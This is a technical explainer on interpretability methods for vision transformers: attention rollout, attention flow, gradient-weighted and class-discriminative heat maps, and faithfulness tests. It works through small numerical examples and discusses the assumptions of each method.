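# Attention rollout and class-discriminative attention maps for vision transformers

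## How a vision transformer classifies an image, and what a heat map should explain

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and classifies it by passing information between them. Attention weights set how much information each patch takes from every other patch. Because each patch has a fixed place in the image, researchers often draw the weights as a heat map over it and read the bright areas as the parts the model used. Attention rollout produces a single map per image by multiplying the weights of all layers together. Class-discriminative attention maps also use the model's score for one chosen class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat can yield one map for "dog" and a different one for "cat".

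### From patches to a class score

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, an architecture designed for machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² patches of P × P pixels each. For example, a 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model flattens the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vector, called a token, represents the patch inside the model. The model also adds an extra token, called the class token or [CLS], to the front of the sequence. This token starts from a learned vector and does not correspond to any part of the image.

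The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, or layers, with the same structure but different weights. Each block updates the tokens z in two steps:

z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each token to a standard range. The "+ z" and "+ z′" are residual connections, which add the block's result to the token instead of overwriting it. The MLP is a small two-layer feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Attention is therefore the only step in which a token can receive anything from another token, which is the main reason people look to the attention weights for an explanation.

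After the last block, a classifier takes only the final [CLS] vector as input, so any information it receives about the dog or the cat must have reached [CLS] through attention in some layer. The transformer that produces this vector is called the backbone. It can learn features before a classifier is attached, even without class labels (self-supervised training). In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' design, the classifier is a single linear layer after fine-tuning.

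### Attention inside one layer

For each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors that it gets by multiplying the token by three learned matrices. The match between the query of token i and the key of token j determines how much i takes from j, and the value of j is what it takes. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation as

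A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

where d is the length of a query or key. The division by √d keeps the numbers moderate: if the components of two vectors are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and very large products would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. The softmax exponentiates each entry of a row and divides it by the total for the row. All weights in the attention matrix A are therefore positive and each row sums to 1, which makes row i of the output a weighted average of the value vectors.

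Consider an image of only two patches, one showing a dog and the other a cat. Suppose that in the last layer the [CLS] row of QKᵀ/√d holds 0, 0.92 and 0.41. The exponentials are about 1, 2.51 and 1.51, their total is 5.02, and division gives the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The whole matrix might look like this:

| Receiving token | From [CLS] | From dog patch | From cat patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
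| Dog patch | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Cat patch | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A real layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and so its own A. The model joins the heads' outputs and mixes them with one more learned matrix. The "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single image produces 144 attention matrices of 197 × 197 entries, about 5.6 million weights. A heat map has only 196 values, one per patch. The usual shortcut is the raw attention map, which *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) describes as the attention of [CLS] in the final layer, averaged over all heads. In the one-head example, this map gives 0.5 for the dog patch and 0.3 for the cat patch.

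### Class scores and gradients

The class score, or logit, is the number that the classifier gives to one class before a last softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To get class scores for the small example, let each value vector hold two numbers, the first feeding the "dog" score and the second the "cat" score. The dog patch has the value (4, −1), the cat patch (−1, 3) and [CLS] (0, 0). Leaving out the residual connections, the normalisation and the MLP, the classifier receives

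0.5 × (4, −1) + 0.3 × (−1, 3) = (1.7, 0.4)

and the model picks "dog".

The gradient of a class score with respect to a number inside the model is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and everything else is held fixed. If the second entry of the cat patch's value rises from 3 to 3.1, the "cat" score rises by 0.03, so the gradient is 0.3. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients for one class.

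Input × gradient multiplies each input by its gradient and adds up the products for each patch. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. If the value vectors are treated as the inputs, the cat patch contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the "cat" score and the dog patch contributes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. These figures are exact because the example is linear once the attention weights are fixed. Real networks are not linear, and the same paper notes that a unit that outputs zero below a threshold has a zero gradient while it is off, even though its being off may affect the result.

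Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, which represent an image as a stack of feature maps, each a grid of activations for one learned feature. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map in the last convolutional layer, then adds the maps together, using these averages as weights. It sets negative values in the sum to zero, which leaves only the places that push the score up.

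### Three different questions

Some readers of a heat map want to know how the model routed information, that is, which tokens [CLS] took from. Others want the evidence for a class c, meaning the patches that raise its score and those that lower it. A third group wants to find the object in the picture. The two-patch image already gives different answers:

| | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
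| Attention weight from [CLS] | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to the "dog" score | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Contribution to the "cat" score | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Location of the cat | no | yes |

The dog patch gets the most attention, but it counts against "cat". Attention weights cannot show this because a softmax never gives a negative number, so someone who reads them as evidence for "cat" would wrongly conclude that the patch supports the class. Attribution methods try to measure the evidence directly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines their task as finding the contribution of each input feature to one chosen output. The resulting heat maps usually show features that raise the output in red and features that suppress it in blue.

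The evidence for a class can also lie outside the object itself. Suppose the training photographs often showed cats and dogs together, and the model learned to treat a dog as a sign of a cat. Give the dog patch the value (4, 2). The "cat" score becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9, the model now picks "cat", and more than half of the score comes from the dog. An accurate map of the evidence for "cat" would be brightest on the dog. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives more ordinary cases, such as a classifier that detects cows by the grass or cars by the road under them.

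A method is class-agnostic if it gives the same map of an image for every class. It is class-discriminative if its maps differ between classes and follow the evidence for each. Selvaraju and colleagues used the second term for maps that localise the target category, which combines evidence with location. In their example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer", while Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, produces nearly identical maps for the two classes. A method can therefore start its calculation from a class score and still not be class-discriminative. They also showed 43 online workers maps for images with exactly two labelled categories and asked which category each map depicted. The workers were right in 44% of cases with Guided Backpropagation alone and in only 61% when it was combined with Grad-CAM.

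### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Evaluations often mix the two qualities, but neither implies the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a language model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

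They conclude from this that neither human judgement nor human labels can measure faithfulness. A person who could tell by eye whether a map was faithful would already have to understand the model, and would not need the map. A neat outline around the cat is plausible but may not be faithful. The map that highlights the dog for "cat" looks like an error but would be faithful to a model that had learned the shortcut.

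Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any summary of a complex model loses something. The results in *Grad-CAM* support this. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the changes with their maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation but still far from 1.

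### The deletion test and the segmentation test

The deletion test puts faithfulness into numbers. The tester ranks the patches or pixels by their scores on the map, masks them step by step, and runs the model again after each step. If the map is right, masking the most important parts first should make the class score or probability collapse early. Petsiuk and colleagues measure this by the area under the probability curve, where a smaller area is better. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) adds the opposite order: with the least important parts masked first, the score should hold up until late. Its summary figure is the average gap between the two curves,

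1/(L + 1) × Σ (score with least important first − score with most important first)

summed over steps 0 to L and then averaged over images. Later papers often use the names positive perturbation for most-important-first and negative perturbation for least-important-first.

For the two-patch image with its original values, the raw attention map passes the test for the predicted class, "dog", but fails it for "cat", so testing only the predicted class would miss the failure. To keep the arithmetic short, masking here sets a patch's value to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged, although in a real test the model recomputes them. The map ranks the dog patch first. For "dog", masking the dog patch lowers the score from 1.7 to −0.3, while masking the cat patch raises it to 2.0. With both masked, the score is 0 in either order, so the average gap over the three steps is 2.3/3, or about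 0.77. For "cat", masking the dog patch raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9, while masking the cat patch lowers it to −0.5. The average gap is −1.4/3, or about −0.47, which is worse than a random order would do on average.

The order of masking also matters. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that a map can wrongly give positive scores to the background or to another animal and still do well with most-important-first masking, as long as those scores are lower than the target's. In its comparison, two methods had very similar results in that order but clearly different results in the reverse order. The two orders can also favour different methods. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports an average gain of 3.97 points over its baseline with least-important-first masking for the predicted class, but its method fell behind by up to 1.2 points in half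 of the most-important-first cases.

There is no neutral way to remove part of an image. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that showing an oval region on a blank canvas may lead a classifier to predict a balloon. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. Brocki and colleagues instead used a strong blur to limit masking artefacts. Scores from the two set-ups are not comparable. Masking tests also rest on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently. If either of two patches is enough for the model to recognise a cat, masking only one changes the output little, even if the model relies heavily on the pair.

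The segmentation test compares the map with a human-drawn outline of the object. The tester splits the map into foreground and background, usually with a threshold. The score is either the share of pixels that agree with the outline or the area the two shapes share divided by the area they cover together (intersection over union). This tests location, which can be useful when someone wants to find objects with a classifier that never saw outlines in training. But by Jacovi and Goldberg's criterion it measures plausibility, and the faithful map that shows the dog as evidence for "cat" would score lower.

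In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) ran both kinds of test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and later work on vision transformers has largely kept using both. They acknowledge that the field has not settled whether a good map should cover the whole object or only the few spots that make the predicted label score highest. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on heat-map methods and still found no common protocol. They caution against comparing a segmentation score with a deletion score.

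## Attention rollout: multiplying attention matrices across layers

The raw attention map comes from the last layer. By then, every earlier layer has mixed information from other patches into the token at the dog's position. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) argued that this mixing makes attention weights unreliable as explanations. They proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input, neither of which uses a gradient or a class score. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together, and attention flow treats the weights as limits on how much information can pass.

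Abnar and Zuidema worked with text, where a token stands for a word. When they plotted the raw attention weights of a small model, they saw distinct patterns only in the first couple of layers. Above the third layer, the [CLS] weights were almost uniform. They suggest this may be because the vectors in deep layers all carry similar information, so the weights there reveal little about individual words.

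A vision transformer can mix information across patches from the start of the network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head's attention reaches, averaging over 128 images. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to most of the image, while others stayed close to the patch being updated. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely across the image.

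### From the residual connection to a formula

The derivation starts from the residual connection around the attention step. Abnar and Zuidema leave out the normalisation and the learned value and output matrices, and write the step as

V_next = V + AV = (A + I)V

V holds the tokens as rows, and A is the attention matrix averaged over heads. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it leaves every token unchanged. The rows of A and of I each sum to 1, which means that the rows of A + I sum to 2. Halving brings the total back to 1:

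Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

The equal split between attention and residual connection comes from this normalisation. Nobody measured it in a trained model.

If x₀ stands for the input tokens, the tokens after the first layer are Â₁x₀, and after the second layer they are Â₂Â₁x₀. For a model with L layers, the rollout matrix is therefore

R = Â_L … Â₂Â₁

If tokens really mix in this way, row i of R gives each input token's share of token i after the last layer. The heat map is the [CLS] row without its first entry.

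*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) describes R as an ordered product of row-stochastic matrices. A matrix is row-stochastic if it has no negative entries and each row sums to 1. The product of two such matrices is also row-stochastic, so the [CLS] row of R gives the input tokens non-negative weights that sum to 1, however many layers the model has.

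### Two layers by hand

This example uses a two-layer model and the image with one dog patch and one cat patch. Each triple below lists how much a token takes from [CLS], the dog position and the cat position, in that order. The zeros are rounded.

| Receiving token | A₁ | A₂ | Â₁ | Â₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) |
| Dog position | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
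| Cat position | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |

According to Â₁, the token at the dog position is 90% dog and 10% cat after the first layer, and the [CLS] token is already 20% dog and 20% cat. When [CLS] attends to the dog position in the second layer, it therefore also receives a little of the cat, and the part of its own representation that it keeps contains both animals. The raw map of A₂ doesn't show this mixing from the first layer.

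Information from the dog patch can reach the final [CLS] token by three paths:

| Position after the first layer | First-layer weight | Second-layer weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 0.36, which is the dog entry in the [CLS] row of Â₂Â₁. The cat entry is 0.12 + 0.025 + 0.135 = 0.28. The remaining 0.36 is the weight on [CLS]'s initial vector, so the full row is (0.36, 0.36, 0.28). The dog patch had 1.67 times the weight of the cat patch in the raw map, but has only 1.29 times the weight under rollout. The gap narrows because [CLS] attended equally to both patches in the first layer and because the two positions exchanged information.

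Each entry of R is a sum over all paths from an input token to an output token, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it. In a 12-layer model with 197 tokens, about 1.7 × 10²⁵ paths connect one patch to the final [CLS] token, but matrix multiplication computes the sum without listing them.

The two-layer product can also be written out as

R = ¼(I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁)

This makes rollout an average over every way of using or skipping the attention in each layer. With two layers, the raw attention of the last layer, A₂, is one of four equally weighted terms. With 12 layers, the last layer's raw attention is one of 4,096. The weight of the term I, in which a token skips attention in every layer, shrinks in the same way. This matches Abnar and Zuidema's plots, in which the traces of the residual connections faded towards the higher layers.

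The order of multiplication matters because the second layer takes the first layer's output as its input. In Â₂Â₁, the later layer is on the left. Swapping the matrices gives a [CLS] row of (0.40, 0.33, 0.27), which describes a model that applies its layers in reverse. The dog patch still ranks first in this example, but swapping the order can change the ranking.

### How the rows of the product become alike

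R has a row for every token, so one could also draw a map for the dog or cat position. In the example, their rows are (0.06, 0.75, 0.19) and (0.06, 0.19, 0.75), each dominated by the token's own patch. The rows tend to become more similar with more layers. Biccari and colleagues measure how much they differ with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two rows that differ most. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when at least two rows have no weight in common.

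The coefficient is 0.8 for Â₁, 0.7 for Â₂ and 0.56 for their product. By a classical result on stochastic matrices, the coefficient of a product cannot exceed the product of the coefficients, and here the two are equal. If the coefficient of R is close to 0, its rows are nearly identical, so the map for [CLS] looks much like the map for any patch. The result does not guarantee this, since a layer with a coefficient of 1 need not shrink the differences between rows. But Biccari and colleagues found that the rows of R became more alike with depth in transformers they trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements.

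They add that similar rows alone are not evidence that a model has learned anything, because multiplying stochastic matrices can produce them regardless of the task. The profile the rows share can still favour some inputs over others, so they also compared trained models with randomly initialised ones and found that the profiles differed.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices Â but treats each weight as a capacity. A maximum-flow algorithm then calculates how much could pass between the final [CLS] token and one input token without exceeding any capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

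For the dog patch, the path through [CLS] has capacities 0.2 and 0.6, so it carries 0.2. The paths through the dog and cat positions carry 0.25 and 0.1, which brings the total to 0.55. For the cat patch, the same steps give 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.45.

| Method | [CLS] | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Attention rollout | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
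| Attention flow | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The flow values do not sum to 1, because the algorithm treats each input token separately and makes the full capacity available every time. Adding up the paths works here only because no two share a link, but in a deeper model they often do. If two paths both need a link with capacity 0.2, they can carry a total of only 0.2, so the algorithm has to solve for the whole network at once.

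Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout was more focused than flow, which spread its weight over a set of the most attended tokens. They explain that rollout passes information on in exactly the proportions given by the attention weights, while flow finds the maximum amount that could get through. In the small example, flow also spreads its weight, giving the dog patch only 1.22 times as much as the cat patch.

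Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as O(d·n²) for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. The rollout figure holds if one wants only the [CLS] row. Multiplying the last layer's [CLS] row by each earlier matrix in turn takes n² multiplications per layer, or fewer than half a million for 12 layers and 197 tokens. Calculating all of R by ordinary matrix multiplication takes n³ per layer, or more than 80 million in total. For the same model, d²·n⁴ is about 217 billion. This bound describes how the work grows and doesn't count actual operations, but it indicates why flow has had little use on images. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) call rollout efficient and flow unfeasible to compute.

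### The experiments of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema tested the two methods on a task where it is clear which word should matter. A model reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not with the nearer noun "cabinets". They trained a transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer to make this prediction from a [CLS] token, and it reached an accuracy of 0.96.

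They needed an independent measure of each word's importance and used two. Blank-out replaces one word at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes, much like a deletion test with a single step. The other measure was the gradient with respect to the input. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by [CLS] weights. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

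| Importance measure | Raw, first layer | Raw, last layer | Rollout, last layer | Flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Input gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow both correlated more strongly than raw attention with blank-out and gradients, by a wide margin on blank-out and a narrower one on gradients. In layers 2 to 5, the correlation of raw attention with blank-out lay between −0.11 and 0.20, while flow reached 0.70 by layer 3 and rollout by layer 5. Results varied widely around these averages. On blank-out in the last layer, the reported spread was 0.24 for rollout and 0.39 for raw attention.

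The first column of the table shows that raw attention in layer 1 did nearly as well as rollout over all six layers, scoring only 0.02 lower on blank-out and 0.01 lower on gradients. This supports the diagnosis, because the first layer is the only one where attention weights still correspond to single words, but it also makes rollout look less necessary.

Results were much weaker on a second model, DistilBERT, a compact pre-trained language model that had been fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences. Abnar and Zuidema compared the last-layer weights with input gradients on 100 samples. The methods' rankings of the words correlated only weakly with the gradients' rankings, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout and flow as slightly better, but the spread around each figure was about 0.2.

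They also looked at single sentences. In a correctly classified one, both methods gave fairly high weights to the subject, "article", and to the misleading noun "systems", so a high weight did not show whether a word helped or hurt the prediction. In a misclassified sentence, both gave a high weight to a plural noun that was not the subject of the missing verb, and replacing it with a singular noun changed the model's answer. For "Mary convinced John of … love", with the pronoun hidden, only flow agreed with the pronoun that the language model BERT preferred. These examples are too few to rank the methods.

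Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow was more reliable than rollout. Rollout follows the attention weights more strictly, but both methods make so many simplifying assumptions that this strictness did not make its results more accurate. They warned readers to interpret the weights from either method with caution. They also suggested adjusting the attention weights with gradient-based attribution, as class-discriminative methods later did. Their blank-out test used only the probability of the correct answer, so it could not show whether a method distinguishes evidence for "singular" from evidence for "plural".

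They also warn that rollout and flow favour the start of the sequence in language models that generate text, because each token in these models cannot attend to later ones. This does not affect standard vision transformers, where all image patches can attend to one another.

### Rollout on images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout in the original vision transformer paper, later in 2020. They applied it to a "Large" model with 24 layers of 16 heads each and drew the result as a map over each photograph. From representative examples and a further random selection of images, they concluded that the model attends to regions that are semantically relevant for classification. They did not mask the bright regions to see whether the prediction changed, so the examples show that the maps are plausible but not whether they are faithful to the model.

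Their short description of the method mentions averaging over heads and multiplying the matrices of all layers, but not the identity matrix. In the two-patch example, leaving out the identity gives a [CLS] row of (0.04, 0.54, 0.42). [CLS]'s own share drops from 0.36 to 0.04. The dog patch still has 1.29 times the weight of the cat patch, but that is a coincidence of these numbers. With other matrices, the cat patch could outweigh the dog patch, so a published rollout map is hard to reproduce unless the paper states how the residual connection was handled.

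Other versions differ only in scale. *GMAR* (2025) writes rollout as a product of A + I without the halving. Each layer then doubles the total, so every entry is 4,096 times larger after 12 layers, but rescaling the map for display removes this factor. The product sign in the formula also runs from layer 1 to layer L, so writing out the factors from left to right in that order gives the reversed product.

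The last steps turn the row into a picture. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) arranges the values on the patch grid, interpolates the grid to the size of the image, and rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The rescaled values no longer show the absolute shares. With only two patches, 0.36 and 0.28 would become 1 and 0, and the cat would appear to have contributed nothing. The study also used rollout during training. Rollout consists of sums and products, so gradients can pass through it, and the researchers could fine-tune a model to bring its rollout maps closer to human attention.

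Rollout does not suit every vision transformer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it for a standard model, on the grounds that it follows the routing of information in the forward pass more closely than gradient methods do. The study does not use it for Swin, which calculates attention within separate windows of the image and has no [CLS] token. Swin's attention matrices do not connect all pairs of tokens, so multiplying them would not give a map of the whole image.

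If a model has global attention but averages its final patch tokens instead of using [CLS], the calculation averages those tokens' rows of R. The implementation documented in *Source code for osc.viz.rollout* has an option for this case that returns one vector for the whole image. Biccari and colleagues, whose model also averages its tokens, rank the inputs by the column sums of R, which gives the same order as the average row.

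### Choices about heads and weak weights

Abnar and Zuidema average over heads for simplicity and also describe how to study one head at a time. For a single head, they use that head's matrix in its layer and treat each layer below as if it had only one head, because the rest of the block mixes the heads' outputs before they reach the next layer.

Suppose the last layer has two heads with [CLS] rows (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which average to the earlier row (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Rollout with only the first head gives 0.44 for the dog patch and 0.20 for the cat patch, while rollout with only the second gives 0.28 and 0.36. Averaging the heads gives 0.36 and 0.28, which doesn't show that the second head draws more on the cat than on the dog.

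In December 2020, jacobgil (2020), in *vit-explain*, a code repository for explaining vision transformers, published an implementation that lets users replace the average with the maximum or the minimum over heads. The maximum keeps a weight if any head assigns it, while the minimum keeps only what all heads share. Neither produces rows that sum to 1, so the rows need normalising again after the identity matrix has been added. If the two heads differ only in the last layer, the three options give:

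| Combination of heads | [CLS] | Dog patch | Cat patch | Dog ÷ cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.29 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.21 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.44 |

A second option, the discard ratio, sets the lowest weights in each layer to zero before the multiplication. The model code in *vc1-large / attn_helper.py*, which has the same options, combines the heads, removes the lowest weights, adds the identity matrix, halves the result and normalises it, in that order. According to a comment in the code, the class token is not dropped, but the code protects only the weight from [CLS] to itself, so the weights from [CLS] to the patches can still be set to zero.

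The code picks the lowest weights from the whole matrix, not row by row. For 197 tokens, a discard ratio of 0.9 keeps about 3,900 of 38,809 weights, or about 20 per row on average, and a ratio of 0.99 keeps about two per row. In the two-patch example, applying a discard ratio of 0.7 to A₂ alone puts six of the nine weights below the cut. One of the six is protected, and the other five become zero, including the weight of 0.3 from [CLS] to the cat position. After normalisation, rollout gives 0.41 for the dog patch and 0.17 for the cat patch, which raises the dog-to-cat ratio from 1.29 to 2.4 for the same model and image.

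jacobgil reports that the minimum, or the maximum together with discarding, seems to work better in practice than the mean. The evidence consists of pictures: four photographs with maximum and discarding, and one with the minimum, each beside the plain version. The discard ratio was 0.9 for three of the four photographs and 0.99 for the one with a dog and a cat. Without a deletion or segmentation test, a cleaner map could mean either that the options removed noise or that they removed weak contributions on which the model relied.

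The choice of layers can also vary. The loop in *vc1-large / attn_helper.py* starts at the attention matrix numbered 11 and skips the earlier ones. Its product therefore traces [CLS] back only to tokens in the middle of the network, and the resulting map misses the mixing between tokens in earlier layers, which rollout was meant to account for.

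## What rollout assumes, and where the assumptions fail

Rollout would give the exact share of each patch in the final [CLS] token if every layer did nothing more than multiply its tokens by Â. With the heads written out and bias terms left out, the attention step of a real layer turns the tokens z into

z′ = z + Σ_h A_h LN(z) W_h

A_h is the attention matrix of head h, and W_h combines the head's value matrix with its part of the output matrix that joins the heads. Rollout simplifies this attention step and the MLP that follows it. It drops W_h, gives the residual path and attention equal weight, averages the heads, removes the normalisation and the MLP, and treats all contributions as positive amounts that add up. Each of these simplifications can change which patch ranks first.

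### An attention weight as a measure of information

A patch contributes αf(x) to [CLS], where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the patch's vector after the value and output matrices. If f(x) is close to zero, the patch contributes almost nothing even when its weight is large. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2020) therefore measures the length of the product, ‖αf(x)‖.

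In the one-layer example, the value vectors were (4, −1) for the dog patch, (−1, 3) for the cat patch and (0, 0) for [CLS]:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog patch | 0.5 | 4.12 | 2.06 |
| Cat patch | 0.3 | 3.16 | 0.95 |

A fifth of [CLS]'s attention goes to itself but adds nothing to its output. The dog patch has 1.67 times the cat patch's attention weight, but 2.17 times its contribution once each weight is multiplied by the length of the patch's value vector. If the cat's value vector were three times as long, its product would be 2.85, and it would contribute more than the dog despite its lower weight.

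Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in the language model BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean in an average head, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The effect was largest for [SEP], a token that marks the end of a passage. BERT gives it very high weights, but weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so length adds variation without systematically reversing the weights. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was (0.06).

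A vision transformer has no [SEP] token, but Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Token Transformation Matters* that background patches can play a similar role. A patch of sky may get a high attention weight and still contribute little if the layer turns it into a short vector.

The value vectors also matter to the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model at all. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they do not. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) summarise the main objection, which is that shuffling the weights often leaves the prediction unchanged. They cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), for the view that an explanation's plausibility to people matters as well as its faithfulness. That may justify showing attention maps to users, but it does not mean that a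 weight measures how much information moves.

The value vectors are one reason shuffling the attention weights can have no effect. If the dog and cat patches had the same value vector, [CLS] would receive the same sum however it divided its attention between them. In BERT, changing the weights on [SEP] does not affect the model's predictions of hidden words, and Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the small vectors that those weights multiply. A map of the weights alone does not show whether the weights matter in a given case.

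Wu and colleagues' repair for images, TokenTM, multiplies the attention paid to token j by a transformation weight,

w_j = (‖ẽ_j‖ / ‖e_j‖) × exp(cos(e_j, ẽ_j)) / Σ_k exp(cos(e_k, ẽ_k))

where e_j is the token before the value and output matrices and ẽ_j the token after them. The first factor is the change in length. If the dog's vector shrinks to half its length and the cat's doubles, the weights 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.25 and 0.6 before the direction factor. The second factor is larger when the vector keeps its original direction.

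Longer vectors have more influence on a sum, so the length factor is clearly justified. The direction factor is harder to justify. A layer may have to rotate a patch's vector into the direction that the classifier uses, and this useful rotation would lower the patch's weight.

### Equal shares for attention and the residual path

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the analysis of lengths to the whole attention block. They found that mixing tokens through attention affected the representations less than earlier work had assumed. This suggests that rollout's share of one half for attention is too large in masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. The finding also helps explain reports that replacing learned attention patterns often does little harm to performance.

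A wrong share does not always spoil the map. The table recalculates the two-layer rollout example with different shares for attention, leaving the rest to the residual path:

| Attention's share, layer 1 | Attention's share, layer 2 | Dog patch | Cat patch | Dog ÷ cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.14 |

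Lowering the share in both layers leaves the ratio unchanged, although this is a coincidence of the chosen matrices. When the share differs between layers, the ratio changes, because [CLS] attended equally to both patches in layer 1 but more to the dog patch in layer 2. A single constant for all layers can therefore give too much influence to a layer that hardly changed the tokens.

Wu and colleagues also object to the equal split, and their length factor lets the balance vary with the layer and the token. But their direction factor sums to 1 over all tokens, so with 197 tokens it averages about 0.005. Unless the length ratios are very large, the residual path then far outweighs attention, and the balance depends partly on how many patches the image has.

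### Averaging the heads

Each head has its own W_h. Replacing the heads with their average is exact only if all these matrices are the same, which would leave little reason to have several heads. In the earlier two-head example, [CLS] gave the dog and cat patches 0.7 and 0.1 in the first head and 0.3 and 0.5 in the second, so the average favoured the dog. If the second head produces vectors four times as long as the first, the totals become 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.9 for the dog and 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.1 for the cat.

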